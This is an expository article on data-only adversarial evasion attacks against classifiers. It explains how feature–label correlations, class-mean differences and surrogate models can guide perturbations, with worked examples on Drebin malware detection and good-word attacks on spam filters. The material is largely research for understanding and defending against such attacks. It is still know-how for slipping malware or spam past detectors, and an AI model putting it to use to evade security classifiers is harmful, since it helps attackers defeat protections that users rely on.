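# Using correlations in training data to design adversarial perturbations against a classifier

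## The attack, the attacker's knowledge and the measures of correlation

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam and legitimate email. It works on *features*, which are numbers computed from the input that record, for example, whether a certain word occurs, how many links an email has, or how bright a pixel is. A learning algorithm sets the classifier's parameters using a training dataset, a collection of examples that are each marked with the correct class, or *label*. An *adversarial perturbation* is a change to an input, made within set limits, that makes the classifier give the wrong label. Research on these perturbations goes back at least to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues began to study how a few careful changes to the text of a spam email could trick a simple filter (Biggio and Roli, 2017, *Wild Patterns*). It became a large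 field about ten years later, after researchers found that invisible changes to pixels could fool deep neural networks.

In most attacks, the attacker learns about the model by reading its parameters or by submitting inputs and observing the outputs. In a *data-only attack*, the attacker uses only the training data, or similar data, to find features that correlate with one label, and then changes those features in the input.

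A malware writer wants a malicious Android app to get past a detector. The writer has a few thousand apps, each labelled malicious or benign, but has no copy of the detector and cannot submit apps to it. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) works through this situation for Drebin, a detector that turns each app into a long list of zeros and ones. Each entry records whether the app contains a particular item, such as a request for permission to send text messages, a call to a system function or a network address. The writer has to decide which items to add and which to remove. If benign apps request some permission far more often than malicious ones do, adding it is a reasonable guess, but it helps only if the unseen detector counts that permission as evidence that an app is benign.

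The *perturbation budget*, written ε when it is a number, is the limit on how much the attacker may change. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) give the usual definition in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*. For a classifier f and an input x with true label y, the altered input x′ is an adversarial example if f(x′) ≠ y and the distance between x′ and x is at most ε. The choice of distance determines which changes fit the budget. As Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) explain in *It Is All About Data*, the L0 distance counts the features that changed, L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, L2 is straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single feature. An L∞ budget suits images because it lets the attacker alter every pixel as long as no pixel changes much. For Drebin, whose features are zeros and ones, L0 is more natural.

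Some limits aren't numerical, though. The malware still has to run, so its writer can safely add a permission but can't remove one that the app needs. The true label also has to stay the same. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan application in which "employed" becomes "unemployed". This changes only one feature, but a model that then rejects the application hasn't made a mistake.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

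An attacker who has the model can calculate which features to change. During training, the algorithm adjusts the parameters θ to lower a *loss* L(θ, x, y), a number that is high when the model gives the correct label y a low score. The attacker keeps θ fixed and changes x to raise the loss, using the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL. This gradient has one entry per feature, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed. The entry's sign gives the direction in which to change the feature, and its size shows how strongly a small change affects the loss. The attacker can also use the gradient of the correct class's score and change x to lower that score. Both methods are *gradient-based attacks*.

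The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Every feature moves by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its entry. Even a small ε can change the model's output a lot because the effects add up. If a model's score is a weighted sum of n features and the average size of a weight is m, the attack shifts the score by εmn, which grows with the number of features. Neural networks aren't weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the attack to work. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the test images after an FGSM step with ε = 0.25.

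A single step relies on the gradient at x staying roughly right across the whole budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made it the standard of comparison in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π moves the result back to the nearest permitted point whenever a step leaves the budget. For each of several test images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points within the budget, and the final losses were close together. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture covers only gradient attacks on the networks they tried, and they acknowledged that rarer perturbations with higher loss could exist.

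### What the attacker knows

A data-only attack is an *evasion* attack, in which the attacker reads the training data without changing it and later alters an input to the finished model. It is easy to confuse with *poisoning* because it uses training data, but a poisoning attacker alters that data, or the training process, so that the resulting model is faulty. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, makes the same distinction, placing poisoning at the training stage and evasion after deployment. In a backdoor attack, the attacker does both, planting a pattern in the training data and then putting the same pattern in the input.

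Evasion attackers differ in what they have to work with. With dataset statistics only, the malware writer is what Demontis and colleagues call a mimicry attacker. Drebin gives each item k a weight and adds up the weights of the items present, with a high total meaning malware. The mimicry attacker doesn't know the weights and estimates each one separately from the collected apps:

ŵₖ = p(xₖ = 1 | malicious) − p(xₖ = 1 | benign)

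The attacker then adds the items with the most negative estimates and removes those with the most positive, as far as the app allows.

The attacker can also use the same data to train a *surrogate model*, a classifier to attack in place of the target. The attacker hopes that the perturbations will *transfer*, meaning that those made for one model also work against another. This attack uses the surrogate's gradients and none from the target. In Demontis and colleagues' version, the attacker also knows which learning algorithm the target used. *Adversarial Example Games* (2020) similarly assumes that the attacker has a dataset like the target's and knows the general family of models. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (2020) describes ways to train useful surrogates on limited data, without any queries.

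A *query attack* requires access to the target's outputs. The attacker submits an input, reads the score or just the label, alters the input and tries again. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker with full access has the target's parameters and can run PGD directly on it.

More knowledge of the model usually means a stronger attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist perturbations on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It kept 46% accuracy against PGD with full access, and more than 64% against perturbations transferred from other models. But the four kinds of attacker can't be strictly ranked, because someone can have data without queries or queries without data. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) sorted 164 attacks on image classifiers. They treat data and queries as separate dimensions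 and add another for how closely the attacker's data match the target's. They found no attacks designed for someone with plenty of data from a source that only partly overlaps with the target's, which they thought was probably the most realistic case.

The usual terms leave out some of this detail. "White-box" means full knowledge, and "black-box" generally means little or none, whether or not the attacker can query the classifier. The malware writer, who has data like the target's and knows its features, is a "gray-box" attacker by Vassilev and colleagues' definitions. Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone attacks with no knowledge. An attacker at least knows what the classifier is for, and needs some idea of what it measures. For instance, adding code that never executes does nothing against a detector whose features are recorded while the program runs.

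### Measures of correlation

A *feature–label correlation* is a statistical association between one feature and the class label. There are several ways to measure it, and they can rank the same features quite differently.

The *class-mean difference*, written δ, is the average of each feature in one class minus its average in the other. For features that are 0 or 1, this is a difference in frequency, so the mimicry attacker's ŵ is a class-mean difference. Its size depends on the feature's units, so a file size in bytes will have a much larger δ than a yes-or-no feature. *Pearson correlation* removes the units by dividing the covariance of the feature and the label (coded as 0 or 1) by the product of their standard deviations, and it ranges from −1 to 1. The *odds ratio* is the odds of the label among inputs that have the feature divided by the odds among inputs that don't, and it equals 1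 when there is no association.

*Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) is the logarithm of how much more often two things occur together than they would if they were independent:

PMI(w, l) = log [ p(w, l) / (p(w) · p(l)) ] = log [ p(l | w) / p(l) ]

Church and Hanks used PMI in 1990 for pairs of words. "Drink" and "coffee", for example, have a high PMI, as *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) recounts. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) measured PMI between a word and a label instead. Its datasets came from crowd workers who read a sentence and wrote three more: one that had to be true given the first, one that might be true, and one that contradicted it. Words like "nobody" and "never" were strong signs of a contradiction. Such a word is a *dataset artifact*, a feature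 that predicts the label because of how people collected the data and is not part of the task.

Suppose such a dataset has 9,000 sentences, of which 3,000 are contradictions, and a certain word occurs in 90 sentences, 72 of them contradictions. The share of contradictions is 80% among sentences with the word and 33.3% overall. The ratio of these shares is 2.4, so the PMI is ln 2.4, or about 0.88. The odds of a contradiction are 72 to 18, or 4, with the word and 2,928 to 5,982, or about 0.49, without it, so the odds ratio is about 8.2. The word occurs in 2.4% of contradictions and 0.3% of other sentences, so δ is 0.021.

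*Local mutual information* (LMI) multiplies PMI by the joint frequency, p(w, l). Here LMI is 72/9,000 × 0.88, or about 0.007. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) used LMI in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* because ranking by p(l | w) alone favours rare phrases. They counted occurrences of phrases rather than sentences, which changes the scale. The table compares the 90-sentence word with a rare word and a common one in the same imaginary dataset.

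| | Rare word | 90-sentence word | Common word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with the word | 5 | 90 | 4,500 |
| Contradictions among them | 4 | 72 | 1,800 |
| PMI | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Odds ratio | 8.0 | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| Class-mean difference δ | 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.150 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| LMI | 0.0004 | 0.0070 | 0.0365 |

PMI is the same for the first two words, although the rare one appears in only five sentences, which is weak evidence of a correlation. *Competency Problems* (2021) makes this objection to PMI and proposes a z-statistic, which measures how many standard errors the label's share of a word's sentences is from its expected value. The z-statistic is about 2.2 for the rare word and 9.4 for the 90-sentence word. Gururangan and colleagues dealt with rare words by adding 100 to the raw counts before calculating PMI. If the other 6,000 sentences split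 evenly between two more labels, this reduces PMI to roughly 0.28 for the 90-sentence word and 0.02 for the rare word.

LMI has the opposite weakness, since it can rank a word highly because it is frequent, even if it predicts the label poorly. In the fact-checking data that Schuster and colleagues analysed, LMI ranked "to be" above "unable to" as a sign of a false claim, though only 50% of the occurrences of "to be" were in claims labelled false, against 88% for "unable to". *AmbiFC* (2021), which describes another fact-checking dataset, also reports word pairs whose LMI was high because they were frequent and not because they predicted the label. An attacker with room to insert one word would probably want a word like the 90-sentence one, which neither PMI nor LMI alone ranks clearly first.

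All these numbers are computed for one feature at a time. A *feature–feature correlation* is an association between two features, such as "drink" and "coffee". Some of these correlations are strict rules. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' example from lending, total debt has to equal mortgage debt plus credit card debt, so a perturbation that changes only one of the three produces a record that a routine check would reject.

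Correlations between features also make it harder to infer a model's behavior from data. If two words always occur together in the training data, they score identically on every measure in the table, but a classifier could put all its weight on the first and none on the second. Inserting the second word alone would then do nothing. A correlation in the dataset therefore doesn't show that a particular trained model relies on it, although for some linear classifiers algebra connects the two exactly. Reliance on a word can be tested directly by inserting or removing it and checking whether the model's output changes, but a data-only attacker cannot run this test on the target.

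## When label correlations match the gradient of a linear classifier

A linear classifier computes a score wᵀx + b and chooses the class by whether the score is above or below zero. Raising feature i by one unit changes the score by wᵢ, regardless of the other features. The gradient of the score with respect to the input is therefore w, and an attacker who can work out w from the data can follow the gradient without access to the model. For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, an exact formula gives the best weights in terms of the class-mean difference δ.

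### The best weights for two Gaussian classes

Suppose half of all emails are spam (y = +1) and half are legitimate (y = −1). Within each class, the features follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ₊ for spam and μ₋ for legitimate email, so δ = μ₊ − μ₋. Both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, which has the within-class variances of the features on its diagonal and the within-class covariances between pairs of features elsewhere.

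The classifier with the fewest errors picks the class under which the input is more probable, so its score can be the logarithm of the ratio of the two probability densities. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is −½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) plus a constant, which is the same for both classes here. Subtracting one from the other gives

s(x) = ½(x − μ₋)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₋) − ½(x − μ₊)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₊)

Multiplied out, both halves contain ½xᵀΣ⁻¹x, and these terms cancel. The rest is linear in x:

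s(x) = δᵀΣ⁻¹x + b, so w = Σ⁻¹δ

Multiplying the whole score by a positive number changes no decisions, so this is usually written as w ∝ Σ⁻¹δ. Statisticians call the method linear discriminant analysis. Whether the data are Gaussian matters less than one might expect. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) points out that fitting the labels by ordinary least squares gives weights in the same direction. For other loss functions, or with regularization, the match is only approximate.

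If the features are independent within each class and all have variance σ², then w = δ/σ², where δ is the difference between the class means. The weights are parallel to δ, so an attacker can find the exact direction of the gradient by computing the two class means. If the variances differ, wᵢ = δᵢ/σᵢ². The weights are then no longer proportional to the mean differences, but they keep the same signs, so moving every feature by ε according to the sign of its correlation with the label is still identical to using the gradient's signs. Naive Bayes spam filters assume this kind of independence. When features are correlated with each other within a class, the signs can differ.

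### Two correlated features

With two features, the formula for the first weight is

w₁ = [δ₁ − (Σ₁₂/Σ₂₂)·δ₂] / v₁

and the second is the same with the indices swapped. The term (Σ₁₂/Σ₂₂)·δ₂ is the class difference in feature 1 that one would predict from the difference in feature 2, and v₁ is the variance in feature 1 that feature 2 can't predict. So a weight depends on how far the feature's class difference exceeds what the other feature already implies. A feature's correlation with the label ignores that comparison.

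Suppose a linear spam classifier uses the number of links in an email and its length, both scaled to have variance 1 within each class. Long emails tend to have more links whether or not they are spam, and the correlation is 0.8. If spam averages one standard deviation more links than legitimate email but is no longer, then δ = (1, 0) and w ≈ (2.78, −2.22). Length has no correlation with the label, yet its weight is four-fifths the size of the weight on links. The classifier uses length to correct the link count, because twenty links in a long newsletter are less suspicious than twenty in a short note. The best classifier using links alone gets 69% of emails right, and adding length raises this to 80%.

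In this example, length is a *suppressor*, a feature that improves predictions despite having no statistical relation to the label. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) traces the term to Conger in 1974 and to Friedman and Wall in 2005. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derive the general two-feature result in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023). If only feature 1 differs between the classes, the best weights are proportional to (1, −c·s₁/s₂), where c is the correlation between the features and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. The email example has c = 0.8 and equal standard deviations, which gives (1, −0.8), the same direction as above.

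An attacker who looks only at feature–label correlations would remove links and leave the length alone, lowering the spam score by 2.78ε. An attacker who follows the gradient's signs would remove links and also pad the email, lowering the score by 5ε. Padding doesn't make a spam email any less spam. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) makes the more general point that changing a suppressor, as length is here, can't affect the target in the real world. The paper criticizes methods for explaining models because many of them report suppressors as important. Suppressors are useful to an attacker, but ranking features by their correlation with the label won't find them.

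A feature's correlation with the label can also have the opposite sign from its weight. If Σ stays the same but spam is also half a standard deviation longer on average, then δ = (1, 0.5) and w ≈ (1.67, −0.83). Longer emails are more likely to be spam, but length lowers the classifier's spam score. This is because a legitimate email with one standard deviation more links would be 0.8 standard deviations longer on average, while spam is only 0.5 longer, so spam is short for the number of links it has. An attacker who uses the correlation signs removes links and shortens the email, but the shortening cancels half the effect of removing links. The score falls by 0.83ε, a third of the 2.5ε that the gradient's signs achieve. With ε = 0.5, the share of spam that the classifier catches falls from 71% to 57% with the correlation signs and to 29% with the gradient's.

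The result can be worse when the features have different variances. Suppose links have variance 1 and length has variance 4, with a covariance of 1.6 (so the correlation is still 0.8), and δ = (0.1, 1), so spam has slightly more links and is clearly longer. The weights are w ≈ (−0.83, 0.58). Removing links now raises the spam score by more than shortening the email lowers it, for a net rise of 0.25ε. At ε = 0.5, the attack increases the share of spam caught from 64% to 70%.

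This reversal depends partly on how the attacker measures the changes. If the attacker could change every feature by the same number of standard deviations, using the correlation signs would lower the score, but only by a sixth as much as using the gradient's signs. When the features have equal variance, the sign rule never moves the score the wrong way with two features, but it can with three. Suppose that all the variances are 1 and that feature 1 has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the other two, which are uncorrelated with each other. If δ = (1, 0.1, 0.1), then w ≈ (3.14, −1.79, −1.79), and lowering all three features by ε raises the score by 0.43ε.

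### Why weights differ from correlations

Haufe and colleagues describe the same mismatch in brain recordings, where researchers often take a classifier's large weights to show which brain areas are involved in a task. In their simplest example, one electrode records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second recording from the first recovers the brain signal perfectly. The weights are therefore 1 and −1, even though the second electrode carries no information about the brain.

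In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the class means differ by 3 in one channel and are equal in the other. The channels' correlations with the label are 0.83 and 0.04. Because the channels covary, the best classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label. They explain that the weights must both amplify the signal and cancel the noise. Amplifying the signal alone would make w parallel to δ, but cancelling the noise pulls w away from the directions in which the noise is strongest. You can't tell from a single weight whether it is amplifying signal or cancelling noise. They note that a weight can even have the opposite sign to the real effect, as the weight on length does above.

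For a linear model, multiplying the weights by the data's covariance matrix Σ recovers the pattern of class differences δ, and multiplying δ by Σ⁻¹ gives back the weights. An attacker who has only the data therefore needs the correlations between features as well as the class averages to reconstruct the gradient.

### A step along the class-mean difference

The sign rule discards the sizes of the class differences, moving a feature with a difference of 0.1 as far as one with a difference of 1. An attacker can instead move the input along δ itself, changing each feature in proportion to its class difference. For a spam email, the new input is x′ = x − ηδ, for some positive η, and the score changes by

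−η·wᵀδ = −η·δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

If no feature is an exact combination of the others, Σ is positive definite, meaning that vᵀΣv is positive for every nonzero vector v. Its inverse is then positive definite too, so δᵀΣ⁻¹δ is positive and the score always falls, even when some weights have the opposite sign to the corresponding entries of δ.

The share of the budget this wastes depends on the angle θ between δ and w. Under a Euclidean (L2) budget ε, the best possible step is along w and lowers the score by ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. A step of the same length along δ lowers it by ε‖w‖cos θ. The efficiency of δ, the ratio of the second reduction to the first, is therefore cos θ = δᵀw/(‖δ‖‖w‖). For δ = (1, 0.5), this is 1.25/(1.118 × 1.863), or 0.6.

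The table compares the attacks on the three email examples. For the first three rows of results, no feature may change by more than ε.

| | δ = (1, 0), equal variances | δ = (1, 0.5), equal variances | δ = (0.1, 1), unequal variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights w | (2.78, −2.22) | (1.67, −0.83) | (−0.83, 0.58) |
| Fall in score, gradient's signs | 5.00ε | 2.50ε | 1.42ε |
| Fall in score, correlation signs | 2.78ε | 0.83ε | −0.25ε (a rise) |
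| Fall in score, step along δ | 2.78ε | 1.25ε | 0.50ε |
| Efficiency of δ under an L2 budget | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

For two features with equal variances and correlation ρ, the efficiency can't fall below √(1 − ρ²). At a correlation of 0.8 this lower bound is 0.6, which δ = (1, 0.5) reaches. At 0.99 it is about 0.14. With many features, the lower bound depends on the ratio of the data's largest variance in any direction to its smallest, and it can be very close to zero.

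The gradient's advantage comes from the low-variance directions. With a correlation of 0.8, links and length have a variance of 1.8 in the direction where both increase, but only 0.2 in the direction where one increases as the other decreases. A small change that adds length while removing links is therefore large relative to the data's spread in that direction, and it changes the classifier's score a lot. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) describes the vulnerability of a Gaussian classifier as a mismatch between the ordinary distance that limits the attacker and a distance that accounts for the data's spread. It also finds that training against perturbations brings the model's gradients closer to the attacker's measure of distance.

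Moving along δ doesn't require the target to be the best linear classifier. For any linear classifier with weights w, the average score for spam exceeds the average score for legitimate email by wᵀδ. If that difference is zero or negative, no threshold on the score classifies the two Gaussian classes correctly more than half the time. So every linear classifier that beats chance on these classes has wᵀδ > 0, and a step against δ lowers its score. No other direction guarantees this, because a step in any direction not parallel to δ would raise the score of some better-than-chance classifier. EleutherAI, a research group, reached a related result for editing the internal representations of neural networks, and describes changes along the difference in means as "worst-case optimal".

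### Many weak features

Two features are enough to show how the attack can fail, but its strength comes from having many features. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) built a model in which the effect of many features is easy to calculate. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y, say, 95% of the time and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak. Each is Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, and they are independent of one another within each class.

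With d = 900 and η = 0.1, each weak feature has a mean of 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other. The sign of one feature predicts the label correctly about 54% of the time. The average of all 900 has the same mean in each class but a standard deviation of only 1/30, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign predicts the label correctly 99.9% of the time.

Now the attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.2 against the label. An input from the positive class then has an average centred on −0.1 instead of 0.1, and the classifier's accuracy drops to about 0.1%. Each change is only a fifth of a feature's standard deviation. The attacker needs only the sign of each correlation and can estimate it from a small dataset. With 50 examples of each class, an attacker would get each sign right about 84% of the time. Shifts in the wrong direction cancel some of the others, but the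 remaining shift still cuts accuracy to roughly 14%.

The attack also works on classifiers other than a simple average. The shift of 0.2 equals δ, so it gives the weak features of a positive input the same distribution as those of a real negative one. A classifier therefore loses on shifted inputs whatever accuracy it gains from these features on normal ones. Tsipras and colleagues used this to prove a bound for any classifier, linear or not. If the strong feature is right 95% of the time, a classifier with 99% accuracy on normal inputs can have at most 19% accuracy under attack. Their proof uses this fixed shift, which does not depend on the classifier, so the bound applies to a data-only attack. They also conclude that such perturbations will transfer between classifiers trained on separate samples from the same source.

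The argument extends to two Gaussian classes with any shared Σ, because subtracting δ from every input of one class moves its whole distribution onto the other's. If the perturbation budget allows a shift by the full δ, correlations between features don't protect the classifier. They matter when the budget is smaller, or when that shift would change what the input really is. For example, a spam email with the links and length of a typical legitimate one may no longer be much use to the spammer.

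A defender can make the weak correlations useless by training against the shift. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in their model, this training produces a linear classifier that gives the weak features zero weight and is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Those features are still as correlated with the label as before, so an attacker studying the data would see no difference. The researchers also found a similar pattern in a linear classifier trained to distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels with very weak correlations, but training against perturbations gave none to pixels whose correlation was below a threshold set by ε.

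Their handwriting experiment also suggests a limit on what the attacker can infer from similar data. In a finite dataset, some pixels correlate with the label by chance. Ordinary training gives weight to those pixels too, but an attacker with a different sample won't see the same chance correlations.

### What a surrogate adds

The efficiency in the email example is only 0.6 because the attack ignores Σ. An attacker with enough data can avoid this loss by training a linear surrogate model. Fitting the weights to all the features together accounts for their correlations and also finds suppressors, so the attacker doesn't have to calculate Σ⁻¹ explicitly. If the target is a linear model fitted in the same way to data from the same source, the surrogate's weights approach the target's as the sample grows, and the efficiency approaches 1.

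*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives the same cosine in a more general analysis of surrogates. The paper approximates the target's loss as linear around the input. Under an L2 budget, the gain from following the surrogate's gradient is then the gain from following the target's own gradient multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two. Using δ as an attack direction amounts to using a very crude surrogate, so the formula measures δ and a surrogate's gradient on the same scale. In this analysis, an attack's success also depends on the size of the target's gradient, which limits the damage any perturbation can do. It depends too on how much the surrogate's loss would change if the attacker had collected a different sample, since perturbations tuned to one sample's quirks are less likely to transfer.

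The size of the sample is a serious problem for a surrogate with many features. Drebin, the Android malware detector, has about 500,000. The class averages require one difference per feature, but the covariance matrix has about 125 billion distinct entries, and no realistic collection of apps determines them all. Regularization, which penalizes large weights, is the usual remedy. For the ridge penalty (the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by λ), the formula becomes

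w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

where I is the identity matrix. With λ = 0 these are the weights from before. As λ grows, λI swamps Σ and w becomes parallel to δ. The class-mean difference is therefore the limit of a linear surrogate with ever stronger regularization, and an attacker can choose anything in between. The target's regularization matters as well. If the email classifier with δ = (1, 0.5) had λ = 1, its weight on length would be positive, and the efficiency of a step along δ would rise from 0.6 to 0.94.

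Even within one session with one person, Haufe and colleagues often obtained considerably different weights from different datasets of brain recordings, while the patterns of class differences stayed relatively stable. The weights varied because they depend on all the noise in the data. A surrogate's weights can likewise differ from the target's if the attacker's emails come from a different source. Suppose links and length have a correlation of 0.8 in the attacker's data but none in the target's, with δ = (1, 0.5) and unit variances in both. The target's weights are then parallel to δ, but the surrogate's weight on length has the opposite sign. An attacker who followed the surrogate's signs would lengthen the email, and would change the target's score by only a third as much as one who followed the plain correlation signs.

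A surrogate is most worth using when the attacker's data closely match the target's and include many examples relative to the number of features. If the attacker has only a few hundred examples from a loosely related source, class averages are probably safer.

Some theory covers surrogates that don't recover the target's weights. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) proves that certain perturbation directions transfer between linear classifiers trained on independent datasets, and between some two-layer neural networks. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) shows that if a generator produces the data from random numbers, any two classifiers that rarely disagree on that data share adversarial perturbations. This result doesn't provide a way to find the shared perturbations from the data.

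### Non-linear models

The gradient of a non-linear model changes from input to input, while δ is a single direction for the whole dataset. Suppose email length, measured from the average, is Gaussian with mean zero in both classes, but has variance 1 for legitimate email and 4 for spam, so very short and very long emails are more likely to be spam. The best score is then ⅜x² minus a constant, and its gradient is ¾x. To evade detection, a long spam email should become shorter and a short one longer. But the class-mean difference and the correlation with the label are both zero, so a linear surrogate would give no direction in which to change the length. The proof that a step along δ always helps does not apply here because it assumes that both classes have the same Σ.

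Non-linear models may still be close enough to linear for the attack to work. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) shifted images of handwritten 3s and 7s along the difference between the two average images, with an L2 budget of 4. The digits remained easy to read, though some had a faint ghost of the other digit. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic classifier, and from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected neural network. It fell much less, from 99.9% to 76%, for a convolutional network, which detects small local patterns.

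Tramèr and colleagues explain the difference by treating each model as a linear classifier applied to features that the earlier stages compute from the pixels. For the attack to work, the final weights have to align with the class-mean difference in those features, and changing the pixels has to move the features in roughly the direction of that difference. The convolutional network met the first condition better than any other model, with a cosine of 0.79 compared with 0.55 for the linear model, but it failed the second.

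They tried the same approach on a version of Drebin reduced to 1,000 features, on which their models scored over 94%. Changing fewer than ten features on average cut a linear model's accuracy to 65% and a neural network's to 72%. They edited lists of zeros and ones rather than apps, so the results don't show that a malware writer could build working apps with the changed features.

Tramèr and colleagues also constructed a case in which the attack can't transfer. They altered two pixels near the centre of each image so that the pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. The product of the two pixels then predicts the label perfectly, but a linear model can't use it. The linear and quadratic models both remained easy to fool. Ordinary gradient-based changes fooled the linear model and changes to the two central pixels fooled the quadratic one, but neither kind worked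 on the other model. Before the alteration, more than 60% of perturbations had transferred between them. A linear surrogate trained on the altered images would be accurate, but an attacker who used it against the quadratic model would change the wrong pixels.

Suppressors also occur in non-linear models, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) treats them as a continuing problem for methods that explain these models. With a linear model, the attacker can calculate a suppressor's weight from δ and Σ, but Haufe and colleagues expect such a formula to exist for non-linear models only in very special cases. An attacker who wants to account for suppressors therefore has to fit a non-linear surrogate and use its gradients.

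## Spam filters and words common in legitimate email

Spam filtering was an early practical test of data-only attacks. The spammer adds words that are common in legitimate email to an otherwise unchanged message. The message is still spam, with a readable sales pitch and working links, but its features look more like those of legitimate email. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) measured how many words a spammer must add to get a message past a filter.

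They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that volunteer Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate before May 2004. They tested the filters on 10,000 messages that other users received the following week. The filters had just under 290,000 features, which were words from the subject and body plus some facts from the headers. Both filters are linear and block a message if its score exceeds a threshold.

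The filters differ in how training sets the weights. *Naive Bayes*, then the most popular method for spam, computes each word's weight from that word's frequencies alone. *Maximum entropy*, better known as logistic regression, fits all the weights together to predict the labels as well as possible. Both thresholds were set to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high figure partly because users mislabel messages. At that setting, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

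### The weight of a word in naive Bayes

Because naive Bayes treats features as independent within each class, the odds that a message x is spam are a product with one factor per feature:

P(spam | x) / P(legit | x) = [P(spam) / P(legit)] · ∏ᵢ [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legit)]

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If a spammer adds a word w that the message lacked, the score changes by

weight(w) = log [ p(w | spam) / p(w | legit) ]

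A word's weight in a naive Bayes spam filter equals its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with spam minus its PMI with legitimate mail, so the weight is negative for words that are more common in legitimate mail. Some versions of naive Bayes also count a word's absence as evidence. The weight is then the logarithm of the odds ratio, which is almost the same for a word that few messages contain.

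Suppose a word occurs in 1% of legitimate messages and 0.2% of spam. Its weight is ln 0.2, or about −1.6. If a filter puts the odds that a message is spam at a million to one, the score is ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8, and adding nine such words brings the odds below even. Naive Bayes counts all nine in full, even if they nearly always occur together in legitimate mail and so are little more than one piece of evidence.

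An attacker can rank words by how much more frequent they are in legitimate mail than in spam. If the frequencies come from the filter's own training data, this ranking exactly matches the order of the filter's weights, because taking a logarithm doesn't change the order. Lowd and Meek note that an attacker who also had the filter's settings could compute the actual weights.

The settings matter most for rare words. A word that occurs in ten legitimate messages and no spam would otherwise have an infinite weight, so the filter adds a small constant to every count. Lowd and Meek used 0.1, which gives the word a legitimate-to-spam ratio of 101 to 1 and a weight of −4.6 when there are equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages. A constant of 1 would give it a weight of only −2.4.

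### Choosing words without access to the filter

Spammers have few of other people's legitimate emails, so Lowd and Meek gave their attacker four public substitutes: Reuters news articles from 1987, word counts for written British English, word counts for spoken British English, and 1992 word counts for USENET, a network of online discussion groups. The spam came from a public archive for April 2004.

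They compared three ways to choose words: at random from a dictionary, by frequency in one of the four collections, and by the ratio of that frequency to the word's frequency in spam. They scaled each filter's weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold, which put the two filters on the same scale. Adding words whose scaled weights sum to −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through.

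| How the attacker chose the words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent, Reuters | 1,350 | 1,420 |
| Most frequent, written English | 1,920 | 2,110 |
| Most frequent, spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 |
| Most frequent, USENET | 898 | 845 |
| Highest ratio, Reuters | 112 | 735 |
| Highest ratio, written English | 133 | 305 |
| Highest ratio, spoken English | 159 | 256 |
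| Highest ratio, USENET | 257 | 149 |

These counts are extrapolations from the typical weight of a word on each list, and Lowd and Meek didn't check them by adding the words to messages. Some counts exceed the number of words on their list, as with the USENET ratio list, which has only 250 words.

Random dictionary words aren't in the table because no number of them would work. Their average weight was positive, so adding them made a message look more like spam. Most email was spam by then, and much of it contained random words that spammers had added to confuse filters. Graham-Cumming (2006) reports a similar result in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* In his 2004 test, only 0.04% of spam messages padded with random words were delivered.

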